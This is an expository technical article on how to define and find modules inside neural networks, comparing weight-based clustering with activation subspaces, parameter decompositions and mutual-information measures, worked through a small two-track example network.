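# Defining neural network modules by causal interaction and information flow

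## What a module is and what connection weights leave out

A module in a neural network is a set of its parts that interact strongly with one another and weakly, or through few variables, with the rest. Engineers sometimes build networks out of separate modules, but more often they train a single network in which every neuron in one layer is connected to every neuron in the next. It is then unclear whether modules have formed inside it. This matters because people can inspect and repair a modular system one part at a time. The answer depends on what counts as interaction. The simplest measure is the strength of the connections, but objections to it have led researchers to look for others.

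### A network as a graph of variables

A neural network is a calculation that we can draw as a graph. Each node is a variable, and an arrow runs from one variable to another if the calculation uses the first to compute the second. A node's value on a particular input is its activation. A typical neuron multiplies each incoming activation by a number called the connection's weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function. One common function, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training adjusts the weights and biases to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are.

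The two-track network is an example small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, two hidden neurons, b and c, and two outputs:

- b = x1 and c = x2
- y1 = b
- y2 = c + w·b

Each of the two inputs is 0 or 1 equally often, and they match 90% of the time. With w = 0, the network has two separate tracks, x1 to b to y1 and x2 to c to y2. With w = 0.1, a weak link also runs from b into the second track. The inputs match so often because features of real data are often correlated too. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, give the example that horses tend to appear against green backgrounds and cars against grey ones. A good measure of interaction has to distinguish agreement between the inputs from an actual link between the tracks.

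Researchers who try to do so borrow a few tools from calculus and information theory. The Jacobian is the table of first derivatives of one set of variables with respect to another. Here it shows how fast each output changes when a hidden activation changes slightly. In the two-track network, the derivative of y2 is 1 with respect to c and w with respect to b, so the link between the tracks is a single entry in the table. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives of the loss with respect to either activations or weights. An entry for two different variables shows whether the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. If the loss is the squared error summed over both outputs, the entry for the activations b and c is 2w, which is zero for separate tracks and 0.2 for weakly linked ones.

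Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Two independent coin tosses share 0 bits, while x1 and its copy b share 1 bit. Neurons b and c share about 0.53 bits whatever the value of w, because they copy inputs that usually agree.

An intervention sets a unit (the smallest item being sorted into modules, such as a neuron) to a chosen value regardless of its inputs, then runs the rest of the network. Forcing b to 1 on an input where x1 is 0 raises y1 from 0 to 1 and y2 by w, but does not change c. So b and c share half a bit of information, though neither affects the other. An ablation is an intervention that removes a unit's contribution, for example by setting the unit to zero or to its average value.

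### Modules as dense clusters of weights

*A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (Amer and Maul, 2019) gives the older definition, in which a modular network is one that breaks into subnetworks based on its pattern of connections alone. The idea comes from graph theory, where modules are groups of nodes with many edges within each group and few between groups.

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, measured how strongly the neurons in trained image classifiers cluster by connection weight. They made every neuron a node and joined neurons in adjacent layers by an edge whose strength was the absolute value of the connection weight, so that −2 and +2 count the same. They left out the biases, ignored the direction of the connections and used no data. They then used an algorithm to look for a division of the graph into 12 clusters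 with a low normalised cut, which is the sum, over all clusters, of the fraction of each cluster's edge weight that leads out of it. Any uneven set of weights will cluster to some extent, so they also shuffled the weights within each layer, usually 50 times, and compared the real network with the shuffled versions.

The real networks often divided more cleanly than their shuffles. Small fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits divided more cleanly than all 50 shuffles in every run without a penalty on the size of the weights. Six networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, each divided more cleanly than at least 99 of 100 shuffles. One experiment closely resembles the two-track network. Each image held two digits side by side, and the correct answer was the last digit of their sum, which a network could find by handling each half separately and combining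 the results at the end. After pruning, which removes the smallest weights, these networks had an average normalised cut of 8.46, compared with 9.18 for their shuffles. The averages were much closer, at 8.92 and 9.04, for networks given the same digit in both halves.

However, after pruning, no small convolutional network (an image network that slides the same small filters across the picture) divided more cleanly than all of its shuffled versions. Under one common weight penalty, the shuffled versions of the fully connected networks divided far more cleanly than the originals.

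### Objections to the weight-based definition

The most obvious problem with a graph built from connection weights is that it leaves out the biases. Take a ReLU neuron that computes max(0, x1 + x2 + β), where each input is 0 or 1 and β is the bias. With β = 0 it responds when either input is 1, with β = −1 it responds only when both are, and with β = −3 it never responds. The weights, and therefore the graph, are the same in all three cases.

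The weight-based graph counts a neuron's connections in full even if the neuron never fires. Filan and colleagues drop a neuron only if pruning has removed all its connections. Language models can have many neurons that never fire. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) ran more than 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of varied text through the OPT family of models. In some layers of the largest model, which has 66 billion parameters, more than 70% of the neurons they examined never fired. These layers were all in the first half of the network. The silent neurons contributed nothing on that text, though some may respond to patterns too rare to appear in it.

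Even neurons that do fire may fire rarely. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, added a mild penalty on activations during training and got language models in which over 99% of the activations in the feedforward layers were zero, with negligible harm to performance. Those layers were gated, as in most recent language models. Each neuron's output in a gated layer is the product of two numbers computed from the layer's input, so if one number is zero, the output is zero, however large the weights used to compute the other.

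More generally, a weight is a multiplier, and its size does not determine what passes along the connection. A connection of weight 5 from a neuron whose activation is always 3 adds a constant 15 and carries no information. Two strong connections can also cancel. If two neurons both copy b, and an output adds five times one and subtracts five times the other, b has no effect on that output. Conversely, in the two-track network with w = 0.1, the link has a tenth of the weight of any other connection, but it still transmits b. Since y2 takes only the values 0, 0.1, 1 and 1.1, reading it to one decimal place is enough to recover b exactly.

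The deepest objection concerns degeneracy, the freedom to change a network's weights without changing what it computes on the data. Filan and colleagues concede a simple case in an appendix: multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's function unchanged. Suppose that b in the two-track network is a ReLU neuron, which does not affect its values of 0 and 1. With w = 0.1, the link between the tracks holds 0.1 of a total edge weight of 4.1, or 2.4%. After the rescaling it holds 0.01 of 12.11, or less than 0.1%. The tracks now look about thirty times better separated, although the network's output is the same on every input. When Filan and colleagues trained networks to be clusterable, they had to fix the size of each neuron's incoming weights to rule out this rescaling.

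That repair covers only one kind of freedom in the weights. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, give another example from attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text. Two of a head's weight matrices affect the output only through their product, so infinitely many pairs of matrices give the same head. They expect trained networks that generalise well to contain further freedoms that can't be identified from the architecture, which would make it harder to tell from the weights what a network computes.

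### The case for weights

Weights still have advantages: they are easy to read and do not depend on a choice of dataset, whereas any measure based on activations can change when the inputs do. Clusters based on weights also seem to reflect something about how a network functions. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) clustered the neurons of image classifiers, first by weights and then by the correlation between activations. They removed each cluster one layer at a time and compared the damage with that from removing random groups of the same size from the same layer. Both methods found unusually many groups whose removal hurt accuracy, and neither was clearly better. However, the typical group was not always more important than a random one, so this is stronger evidence that weight clusters can guide a search for modules than that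 they divide the whole network correctly.

The case gets stronger when training forces most weights to zero. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) compares such models with dense ones of similar quality and finds that the smallest part that can still do a given simple task is roughly 16 times smaller in the sparse models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights and finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models. Most networks in use are dense, however, and the same weight in a dense network can take part in many different computations.

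One can test how closely connections track function by fixing the connections in advance. Béna and Goodman built networks from two groups of 25 neurons, gave each group its own digit to recognise, and varied the share of possible connections between the groups. The task required the groups to exchange roughly one bit. Q, the standard graph measure of modularity, can reach at most 0.5 in these networks, and a score above 0.4 means that fewer than about one in nine of the possible cross-connections exist. Even with so few cross-connections, the groups specialised only weakly in their own digits until Q approached its maximum, when specialisation rose sharply. Specialisation also fell when the two digits tended to be the same. These were small networks on an artificial task, but they show that groups with few connections between them do not necessarily specialise in different functions.

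### What a better definition has to do

These objections suggest what a replacement should do. First, it should score a partition of the network, which assigns every unit to exactly one module. Dividing the two-track network into its tracks is sensible, for example, but grouping x1 and y1 with c, and x2 and y2 with b, is not. The natural score for the whole network is the score of its best partition.

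The score should also be highest when the modules exchange nothing, and lowest when every group of units exchanges as much with any other group as it does internally, so that no division is better than another. Amer and Maul describe a problem for graphs, which is that putting every node into one group leaves no edges between groups and so looks perfect if those edges are all the score counts. The score therefore needs a baseline, such as the result expected from random connections.

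Modules can contain modules, as organs contain cells. A group of neurons that detects cars may include smaller groups that detect parts of cars. A definition of a module should also apply inside each module, and there may be no single correct number of modules.

Finally, the score should measure information flow rather than architecture. Connections into a neuron that never fires should not affect the score, and neither should a rescaling that leaves the network's function unchanged. Measuring shared information is not enough either, since b and c share half a bit without exchanging any. This motivates interventional information, which is mutual information computed from the responses to interventions.

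Someone who defines modules by weights could dispute this last requirement, because training acts directly on the weights, and an account of why it produces modules might reasonably be about them. But the loss usually depends on the weights only through the outputs, so two settings of the weights that give the same outputs are equally good. Penalties on the size of the weights are a common exception, so the dispute is not quite settled. None of these requirements singles out one formula, and they rest more on intuition about clear cases than on proof.

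Whatever the formula, finding modules takes four steps:

1. Choose the units. Neurons are the obvious candidates but can be the wrong ones. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, studied networks in which no sorting of neurons separated two tasks well, and found a much clearer separation between combinations of neurons.
2. Measure how strongly the units interact, and record the results in an interaction graph, whose nodes are the units and whose edge weights are the measured strengths. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, for instance, fill in such a graph with a measure based on gradients.
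3. Partition the graph into modules.
4. Test the result by intervening on the network. The standard that Saha and colleagues take from neuroscience is double dissociation: removing part A harms only function A, and removing part B harms only function B. In the two-track network with w = 0, setting b to zero spoils y1 and leaves y2 intact, and setting c to zero does the reverse. With w = 0.1, setting b to zero also shifts y2, by at most 0.1, and one has to decide how much spillover to allow.

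## Choosing the units: neurons, directions or subspaces

The choice of units comes first because it can determine whether any modules appear. A network stores a layer's activations as a list of numbers, one per neuron, but other coordinates describe the same activations equally well. If we rotate the activations and undo the rotation in the next layer's weights, the neurons' individual values change, but the network's output stays the same on every input.

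Take the two-track network with w = 0 and rotate its hidden layer by 45 degrees. The neurons b and c give way to

- u = (b + c)/√2
- v = (c − b)/√2

and the output weights change to compensate:

- y1 = (u − v)/√2
- y2 = (u + v)/√2

Substituting u and v gives y1 = b and y2 = c, as before. But each hidden neuron now connects to both inputs and both outputs with the same strength, about 0.71, so no division of the neurons looks better than any other. Ablation doesn't reveal the tracks either, since setting u to zero lowers both outputs by (b + c)/2. The tracks still exist, but they run along combinations of u and v.

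Transformers have this freedom too. Each block reads from and adds to a running sum called the residual stream. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the argument for a block that computes W_out σ(W_in x), where x is the stream and σ is a nonlinear function. If we rotate x by a matrix R, replace W_in with W_in Rᵀ, and replace W_out with R W_out, then σ receives the same input as before, because RᵀR is the identity, and the block's output is rotated to match the stream. LayerNorm, a common rescaling step, breaks this invariance because it subtracts the average activation, which singles out one direction. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for compressing language models, uses the invariance in models with RMSNorm, which only divides by the length of the activation vector. A single coordinate of the residual stream in these models is therefore an arbitrary unit.

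### When single neurons are the right units

The argument fails if a nonlinear function acts on the rotated neurons. Suppose u and v pass through a ReLU. When x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, v is −0.71, the ReLU turns it into 0, and both outputs become 0.5 instead of 1 and 0. A function that acts on each neuron separately gives the neurons' axes a special status, which researchers call a privileged basis. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tests this by applying the nonlinearity along other axes. After training, the activations lined up with those axes and not with the neurons.

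Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, show how much the choice of units can matter. They looked for the smallest set of units in the language model Llama 3.1 8B that could still make verbs agree with their subjects when all other units were fixed at their averages. Using neurons inside the feedforward layers, just after the nonlinearity, gave sets about 100 times smaller than using the coordinates of the same layers' outputs, just one matrix multiplication later. A poor choice of units can therefore make a simple behaviour seem to involve far too many parts. With a better method of ranking the neurons, about 200 were enough, which matched sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that redescribe activations using many directions, few of them active at once. However, the test sentences followed simple templates, and a small set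 of neurons for one behaviour may still overlap with the set for another.

A theoretical argument for neurons also comes from *Contravariance Theory* (2026), which considers pairs of networks with ReLU or softplus (a smooth version of ReLU) whose adjacent layers match up to a linear map. If the task is hard enough and the networks make real use of their nonlinearities, they must also match neuron by neuron, apart from order and scale.

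Still, a privileged basis does not guarantee that each neuron represents a single variable. In *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2025) worked out exactly when each neuron does so in a simple linear network. The network has to encode several variables, called sources, and reconstruct them perfectly. Its activations can't be negative, and it minimizes the sum of their squares plus a penalty on the weights.

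Suppose that two sources, s1 and s2, average zero and are uncorrelated. A mixed neuron has activation s1 + s2 + β, where the bias β is just large enough to prevent negative values. Two separate neurons, s1 + β1 and s2 + β2, need biases of their own. The varying parts cost the same in both arrangements, so mixing saves activity when β² < β1² + β2². Now compare two datasets:

- **A square.** Each source is 1 or −1, in all four combinations. Both can be −1 at once, so β = 2, and mixing costs 4 against 1 + 1 = 2. Separate neurons are cheaper.
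- **A diamond.** One source is 1 or −1 while the other is 0. The sum never falls below −1, so β = 1, and mixing costs 1 against 2. The mixed neuron is cheaper.

The sources are uncorrelated in both datasets. What differs is their joint range, meaning which combinations of values occur. For the general condition, subtract each source's average and, where necessary, flip its sign so that its minimum is no further from zero than its maximum. Each neuron in the best code then encodes at most one source if, for every set of weights w that mixes sources,

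(min w·s)² + Σ wⱼwₖ⟨sⱼsₖ⟩ > Σ (wⱼ min sⱼ)²

The minima and the averages (angle brackets) are taken over the data, and the sum on the left covers all pairs with j ≠ k. The condition holds whenever every pair of sources reaches all four combinations of its extreme values. The inputs of the two-track network meet this requirement even though they match 90% of the time, so the optimal code gives each input its own neuron.

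Dorrell and colleagues found the same pattern in nonlinear networks. They trained a ReLU network on images with one lit pixel to report which region the pixel was in and where it lay within that region. When the two answers were independent, the neurons specialised, but only with penalties on activity and weights. Removing the corner combinations from the data made the neurons mix the two answers, while correlations that kept every combination reduced specialisation much less. The theory assumes perfect reconstruction, but a network that is allowed small errors ignores very rare combinations.

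A neuron can also seem to encode several variables when it encodes only one. In another of their experiments, a network tracked three objects with correlated positions, and each neuron encoded one object. To an experimenter who knew of only two of the objects, the neurons for the third would seem to respond to both known objects.

### Looking for separate subspaces

When neurons do mix functions, the functions may still occupy separate directions, or separate subspaces made up of several directions. Saha and colleagues looked for them by multiplying a layer's activations by a matrix M and cutting the result into three blocks, one for function A, one for function B and one for everything else. They gave M increasing amounts of freedom:

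- **Permutation:** M only reorders the neurons, so each neuron belongs to a single block.
- **Orthogonal:** M can also rotate the activations, which preserves lengths and angles.
- **Invertible:** M can also stretch and shear them, with a limit on how much more it stretches one direction than another.

A rotation may not be enough. Suppose two neurons hold s1 + s2 and s2, so the network writes s1 along (1, 0) and s2 along (1, 1). These directions are 45 degrees apart, so no rotation can place them on separate axes, but subtracting the second neuron's value from the first's separates them.

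For recurrent networks, they trained M together with a linear readout from each block, so that each block held enough information to do its task. For pretrained vision and language models, they used matched examples. In the style block, for instance, training drew together pictures of different scenes in the same style and pushed other pictures apart.

They tested the recurrent networks by setting one block to zero at every time step, and scored the result with a double dissociation index:

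DDI = max(min(S_A, S_B) − max(C_A, C_B), 0)

Removing task A's own block lowers accuracy on A by S_A, and removing B's block lowers it by C_A. S_B and C_B are defined the same way for task B. In one experiment, networks received noisy motion and colour signals and reported whichever one a cue indicated, with 87% accuracy. Removing the motion block cut accuracy on motion by 36 points and on colour by 4. Removing the colour block cut accuracy on colour by 31 points and on motion by 3. The index is 0.31 − 0.04, or about 0.28 before rounding. The index could hardly have exceeded 0.37, since guessing would be right half the time. Only general invertible maps reached this value, while permutations and rotations stayed near zero.

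The main experiment used networks trained on 11 tasks at once. In the Anti task, the network responds in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in DM1 it reports the stronger of two stimuli. In networks with softplus neurons, assigning each neuron to the task that made its activity vary more gave an index of 0.59. A rotation raised the index to 0.73, and an invertible map raised it to 0.70. Every rotation is also an invertible map, so training did not find the best invertible map. In networks with tanh neurons, whose outputs run from −1 to 1, the same assignment scored 0.00 and the best permutation only 0.08, but a rotation reached 0.37 and an invertible map 0.47. The range theory suggests one reason for the difference, since it requires activations that are never negative, which is true of softplus but not tanh. But it also requires a penalty on activity, and the training that Saha and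 colleagues describe does not include one.

The vision and language models showed a similar progression. The table gives results for Swin-Base, an image model, and GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Measure | No separation | Permutation | Orthogonal | Invertible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh network, Anti and DM1 (DDI) | 0 | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Swin-Base, style ratio | 1 | 1.10 | 7.2 | 16.1 |
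| Swin-Base, content ratio | 1 | 1.02 | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| GPT-2 XL, syntax score | 0 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| GPT-2 XL, meaning score | 0 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.79 |

The style ratio compares how often an image's nearest neighbours share its style in the style subspace with how often they do in the content subspace. The content ratio makes the same comparison for shared content, with the subspaces swapped. The language scores measure how much better the intended subspace is than the other one at retrieving a sentence with the same grammar or the same meaning. Most of the other image models also separated style from content well, but the ratios for the ResNets, a family of convolutional networks, stayed below 1.3 even with invertible maps.

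Retrieval is weaker evidence than ablation because it shows that two kinds of information sit in different subspaces, but not that the rest of the network uses them separately. In the motion and colour networks, for example, single directions predicted the strength of each signal well, yet removing any one of these directions changed accuracy by less than half a point.

### Whether a flexible map can always find a separation

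If M were flexible enough, it might find a separation in any network, and the result would mean nothing. This worry is justified for unrestricted maps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, such maps can match any network to any algorithm. They tested a match by copying part of the transformed state from one input's run into another's and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Nonlinear maps passed this test perfectly even on language models with random weights, which could not do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only once a model was fully trained. The restriction to linear maps therefore matters, although it assumes that networks encode information linearly.

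In Saha and colleagues' own checks on the motion and colour networks, learned maps had an average index of 0.26, compared with 0.01 for maps trained on shuffled answers and 0.0009 for random maps with the same amount of stretching. More convincingly, the method failed to separate pairs of tasks that shared much of their computation, for which the best index with any linear map tested was 0.05. It also failed to separate the content of a digit image from the digit's category, as it should, because the content determines the category.

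These checks make it unlikely that the separations are purely an artefact of the method, but their size is less certain. Some of the maps for image models stretched one direction about 10,000 times more than another. For the recurrent networks, the researchers kept whichever version of each map did best on a rough substitute for the index, although they calculated the final scores on new trials.

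Optimisation can exaggerate effects in other ways. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) copied the component of a small language model's final state along a learned direction from one input's run to another's. This moved the answer three times as far as copying the whole state did. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so if the whole state has an effect of 1 and one direction contributes 3, the rest must contribute −2. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained the direction to reproduce the network's actual effect rather than to produce a larger one.

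A subspace can appear to matter when the network does not use it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes directions that combine two components, one that varies with the input but has no effect on later computation, and another that could affect the output but normally stays constant. Copying activity along such a direction changes the output through a route the network does not normally use. In the paper's small example, rotating the layer makes the misleading direction and the genuine one swap roles, so identifying which direction is misleading also depends on the choice of axes.

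The method of Saha and colleagues also requires someone to name the two functions in advance, so it can only confirm a division that someone already suspects. It also leaves a large remainder, the third block, whose removal from the motion and colour networks cut accuracy on both tasks from 87% to 72%. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) avoids naming functions by learning a rotation that splits the activations into subspaces with little mutual information. The local interaction basis also chooses its directions without named functions. Both methods already use a measure of how the units relate when choosing them.

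### Weights and attention heads as units

A module can also be a set of weights instead of activations. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, argue that several computations can share a neuron, like a wire, even if each uses its own weights. They froze a trained network and learned which weights it needed for each task. One network had to add two separate pairs of numbers. Removing the weights for the first sum cut accuracy on it from 100% to 2% but left the second at 100%, and removing those for the second had almost exactly the reverse effect. The network had learned addition twice, so separate modules can have the same function.

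However, individual weights change when the activations rotate. More recent methods, such as *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), therefore split each weight matrix into simple pieces that add up to the original. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes such a piece as reading the activations along one direction and writing the result along another. If the activations and the reading direction rotate together, the value it reads stays the same.

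Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied this idea to a language model with 67 million parameters. They looked for a set of pieces where only a few are needed at each position in a text, and any combination of the others can be removed there with little effect. The model used about 10,000 pieces in total, with an average of 205 at each position.

Their results also count against using attention heads as units, though heads are a natural choice because the architecture gives each one its own weights and attention pattern. In the layer they examined most closely, none of the pieces that determine where the model attends was confined to one head. A single pair of pieces directed attention to recent words across several heads, and removing that pair's contribution destroyed the behaviour in all of them, so treating each head as a unit would have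 counted one mechanism several times.

The split that uses the fewest pieces is not always the right one. In the two-track network with w = 0, the output weights split equally well into one piece per track or into one piece for u and one for v. When both inputs are 1, the track split uses two pieces, while the u/v split uses only u because v is zero. When the inputs differ, the track split uses one piece and the u/v split uses two. If the inputs match 90% of the time, the track split uses 1 piece on average and the u/v split uses 0.65, so counting pieces favours the split that mixes the tracks.

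The decomposition of the language model is also incomplete. With only the pieces marked as necessary, the model performed about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. Removing the other pieces in the most damaging combinations could still ruin its output, although Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a good decomposition should hold up under every such removal. They also developed a way to cluster the pieces into larger components but rarely used it, because most pieces made sense on their own.

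## Measuring the information that units share

Mutual information avoids several of the problems with connection weights. A neuron that never fires has a constant activation, so it shares 0 bits with every other unit. Multiplying a neuron's activations by ten leaves its mutual information with other units unchanged, because the new values determine the old ones. Mutual information also detects any kind of dependence, whereas correlation detects only linear relationships. If a unit's activation is −1, 0 or 1 equally often, it has no correlation with its own square, but the two share 0.92 bits.

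### From pairs of units to partitions

The calculation starts from entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable in bits:

H(B) = −Σ p(b) log₂ p(b)

The mutual information between two units B and C is then

I(B;C) = Σ p(b,c) log₂ [p(b,c) / (p(b) p(c))] = H(B) + H(C) − H(B,C)

where H(B,C) is the entropy of the pair. In the two-track network with w = 0, b and c have an entropy of 1 bit each. The pair is (0,0) or (1,1) with probability 0.45 each, and (0,1) or (1,0) with probability 0.05 each, which gives 1.469 bits. So b and c share 1 + 1 − 1.469 = 0.531 bits. Put another way, knowing b leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about c, and 1 − 0.469 = 0.531.

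The formula also works for groups if we replace each unit's activation with a list of the group's activations. With w = 0, the groups {x1, b, y1} and {x2, c, y2} share 0.531 bits. If we swap b and c, both inputs can be recovered from either group, so the groups share all 1.469 bits. The first partition, which is the sensible one, therefore has the lower mutual information.

For more than two variables, multi-information (also called total correlation) adds up the separate entropies and subtracts the joint one:

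TC(X₁, …, Xₙ) = Σ H(Xⱼ) − H(X₁, …, Xₙ)

It is zero when the variables are independent. To score a partition, we use the entropy of each block of variables instead of the entropy of each variable. *Prediction and Modularity in Dynamical Systems* (2011) extends this to systems that change over time, using a quantity called stochastic interaction:

Σ H(block's next state | block's current state) − H(system's next state | system's current state)

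This is the information lost by predicting each block from its own past alone. The paper's example has four on/off nodes, with all combinations of starting states equally likely. Node 1 becomes (1 OR 2), node 2 becomes (1 AND 2), node 3 takes the majority value of nodes 2, 3 and 4, and node 4 becomes (3 OR 4). The pairs 12 and 34 interact only through node 2's effect on node 3, which determines node 3's next state when nodes 3 and 4 differ. They differ half the time, so splitting the system into these pairs loses half a bit.

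| Partition | Information lost (bits) | Probabilities to learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1234 | 0.00 | 240 |
| 12 / 34 | 0.50 | 24 |
| 12 / 3 / 4 | 1.31 | 16 |
| 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 | 2.31 | 8 |

No other division into two blocks loses as little as 12/34. But a single block appears perfect, as it does with graphs and multi-information. Earlier researchers penalised large blocks, an approach that *Prediction and Modularity in Dynamical Systems* criticises as ad hoc. It instead looks for the partition that would best predict the system for someone who has to learn its behaviour from limited data. A block of k nodes has 2ᵏ(2ᵏ − 1) transition probabilities to learn, so large blocks need far more data. As the data grow, the best partition moves up the table from four separate nodes to one block. This gives the penalty a clear meaning and allows for modules within modules, but the best partition depends on how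 much data the learner is assumed to have.

### Information that comes from shared inputs

Suppose a network uses one track to count the ducks in photographs and a separate track to count the shadows. Ducks cast shadows, so photographs with many ducks tend to have many shadows, and the activations in the two tracks rise and fall together. The tracks share information, although neither sends any to the other, because the photograph is a confounder (a common cause of both). In the two-track network with w = 0, confounding accounts for all of the 0.531 bits. Confounding is hard to avoid because every unit in a network ultimately depends on the same input.

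The usual remedy for a confounder is to hold it fixed. The information that B and C share once we know the input X is

I(B;C|X) = H(B|X) + H(C|X) − H(B,C|X)

But in a deterministic network the input determines every activation, so all three terms are zero. The result is zero for b and c, as it should be, but also for b and y1, even though y1 is a direct copy of b. Subtracting the information that B, C and X have in common fails for the same reason. That quantity is I(B;C) − I(B;C|X), which equals I(B;C) here, so the subtraction always leaves zero.

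Conditioning on the input treats anything that can be computed from it as already known. Suppose one module finds the prime factors of a large number and passes them to a second module, which also receives the number itself. By this measure, the second module gets no new information from the first, because the number determines its factors, even though the first module has done the hardest part of the calculation.

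One could hold fixed only one feature of the input, such as whether the photograph contains any ducks. That leaves some uncertainty to measure but also some confounding, because photographs with ducks still differ in how many they contain. Interventional information avoids this trade-off because b is set independently of the input.

### Estimating information from activations

The two-track network has only a few possible states, so we can calculate its mutual information exactly. Real activations are usually continuous, and then the exact value may be useless. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) examines the information between the input and one layer of a deterministic network whose nonlinear function always increases, such as tanh. If the inputs are continuous, this information is infinite. If they come from a finite dataset,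 it equals the dataset's entropy for almost any setting of the weights, so training cannot change it.

Different inputs almost always produce different activations, and exact mutual information counts a difference in the thousandth decimal place as fully as any other. This can also affect the mutual information between two neurons. If every neuron takes a different value for each of 4,096 equally likely inputs, any two neurons share exactly 12 bits, whether or not they are connected.

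A weak link has a similar effect in the two-track network. With w = 0.1, one can read b from y2, so the two tracks share 1 bit instead of 0.531. They still share 1 bit with w = 0.000001, so exact mutual information does not distinguish a strong link from a negligible one.

#### Bins and noise

The simplest remedy is binning, which sorts activations into ranges and treats each range as a single value. If we round y2 to one decimal place, a link of w = 0.1 still raises the shared information to 1 bit, but rounding hides the effect of a link of w = 0.01, and the figure falls back to 0.531 bits. With two decimal places, it returns to 1 bit. The result therefore depends on bin width as well as on the network.

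When Goldfeld and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment with different bin sizes, the estimates changed differently during training. With very small bins, they approached the entropy of the dataset. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) notes that when the bins are wider than the gaps between clusters of activations, most of the data fall into one bin and the estimate is close to zero. Goldfeld and colleagues conclude that binned estimates measure how tightly the activations cluster, which may be worth knowing but is not the amount of information in the layer.

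Their own solution was to add random noise to every hidden neuron, both in training and in use. This makes the information finite. For a single neuron, it is roughly the logarithm of the number of clusters that one can tell apart through the noise. A network that recognised handwritten digits made about 50 errors without noise, 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and 2,200 with 0.5. The advantage of this method is that later layers can't use details that the noise hides, because the noise is part of how the network works. But someone still has to choose the noise level, and the result describes the noisy network, not the original.

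#### Too few samples

The number of samples needed to measure a layer's information accurately grows exponentially with the number of neurons. In one experiment, Goldfeld and colleagues needed 4 billion samples in theory, but they used 4 million after checking that adding more did not change the result.

With too few samples, almost every observation looks unique, and unrelated units seem to share a lot of information. *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) appears to contain an example. It recorded which positions each attention head attended to most on 500 maths problems, and treated each sequence of positions as one symbol. In the first layer of the language model BERT, almost every pair of heads shared about 6.215 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Bouchaffra interprets this as high redundancy. But 6.215 is also the natural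 logarithm of 500, the largest value that 500 examples can give. Heads would be expected to reach this value if nearly every problem produced a unique sequence in every head, regardless of what the heads had in common.

The same ceiling could explain the study's main finding, that groups of three heads are redundant. For heads 0, 1 and 2 of GPT-2's first layer, the three-way score was about −5.4. If heads 0 and 2 give every problem its own symbol, the size of this score is just the entropy of head 1. The scores that Bouchaffra built from entropies and pairwise information were still somewhat useful for choosing which heads to remove. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% of GPT-2's heads raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38 for random removal. Random removal sometimes did better when fewer than about 12% of the heads were removed.

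#### An estimate based on similarity

Another approach compares activations directly instead of sorting them into bins. Shaker, Yu and Alesiani (2021), in *Modular-Relatedness for Continual Learning*, propose using it to group neurons, in three steps:

1. For n inputs, make an n × n table whose entry for inputs i and j is exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/2σ²), where xᵢ is the list of a group's activations on input i. The entry is 1 for identical activations and close to 0 for very different ones. Divide the table by the sum of its diagonal and call the result A.
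2. Find the eigenvalues λᵢ of A, which are the factors by which it stretches the directions it does not turn. The matrix-based Rényi entropy is H_α(A) = log₂(Σ λᵢ^α) / (1 − α), where α is a number chosen in advance.
3. Make a table B for the second group. Multiply A and B entry by entry and rescale the result to get the joint entropy. The shared information is H_α(A) + H_α(B) − H_α(A,B).

For b and c in the two-track network with a small σ, the separate tables each have two nonzero eigenvalues of 0.5, and the joint table has eigenvalues of 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05. The estimate approaches the usual 0.531 bits as α approaches 1, but it is 0.714 bits when α = 2. The width σ affects the estimate much as bin width does. When σ is very large, all inputs look alike and the information is zero. When σ is very small, every continuous activation looks unique and the estimate rises to log₂ n.

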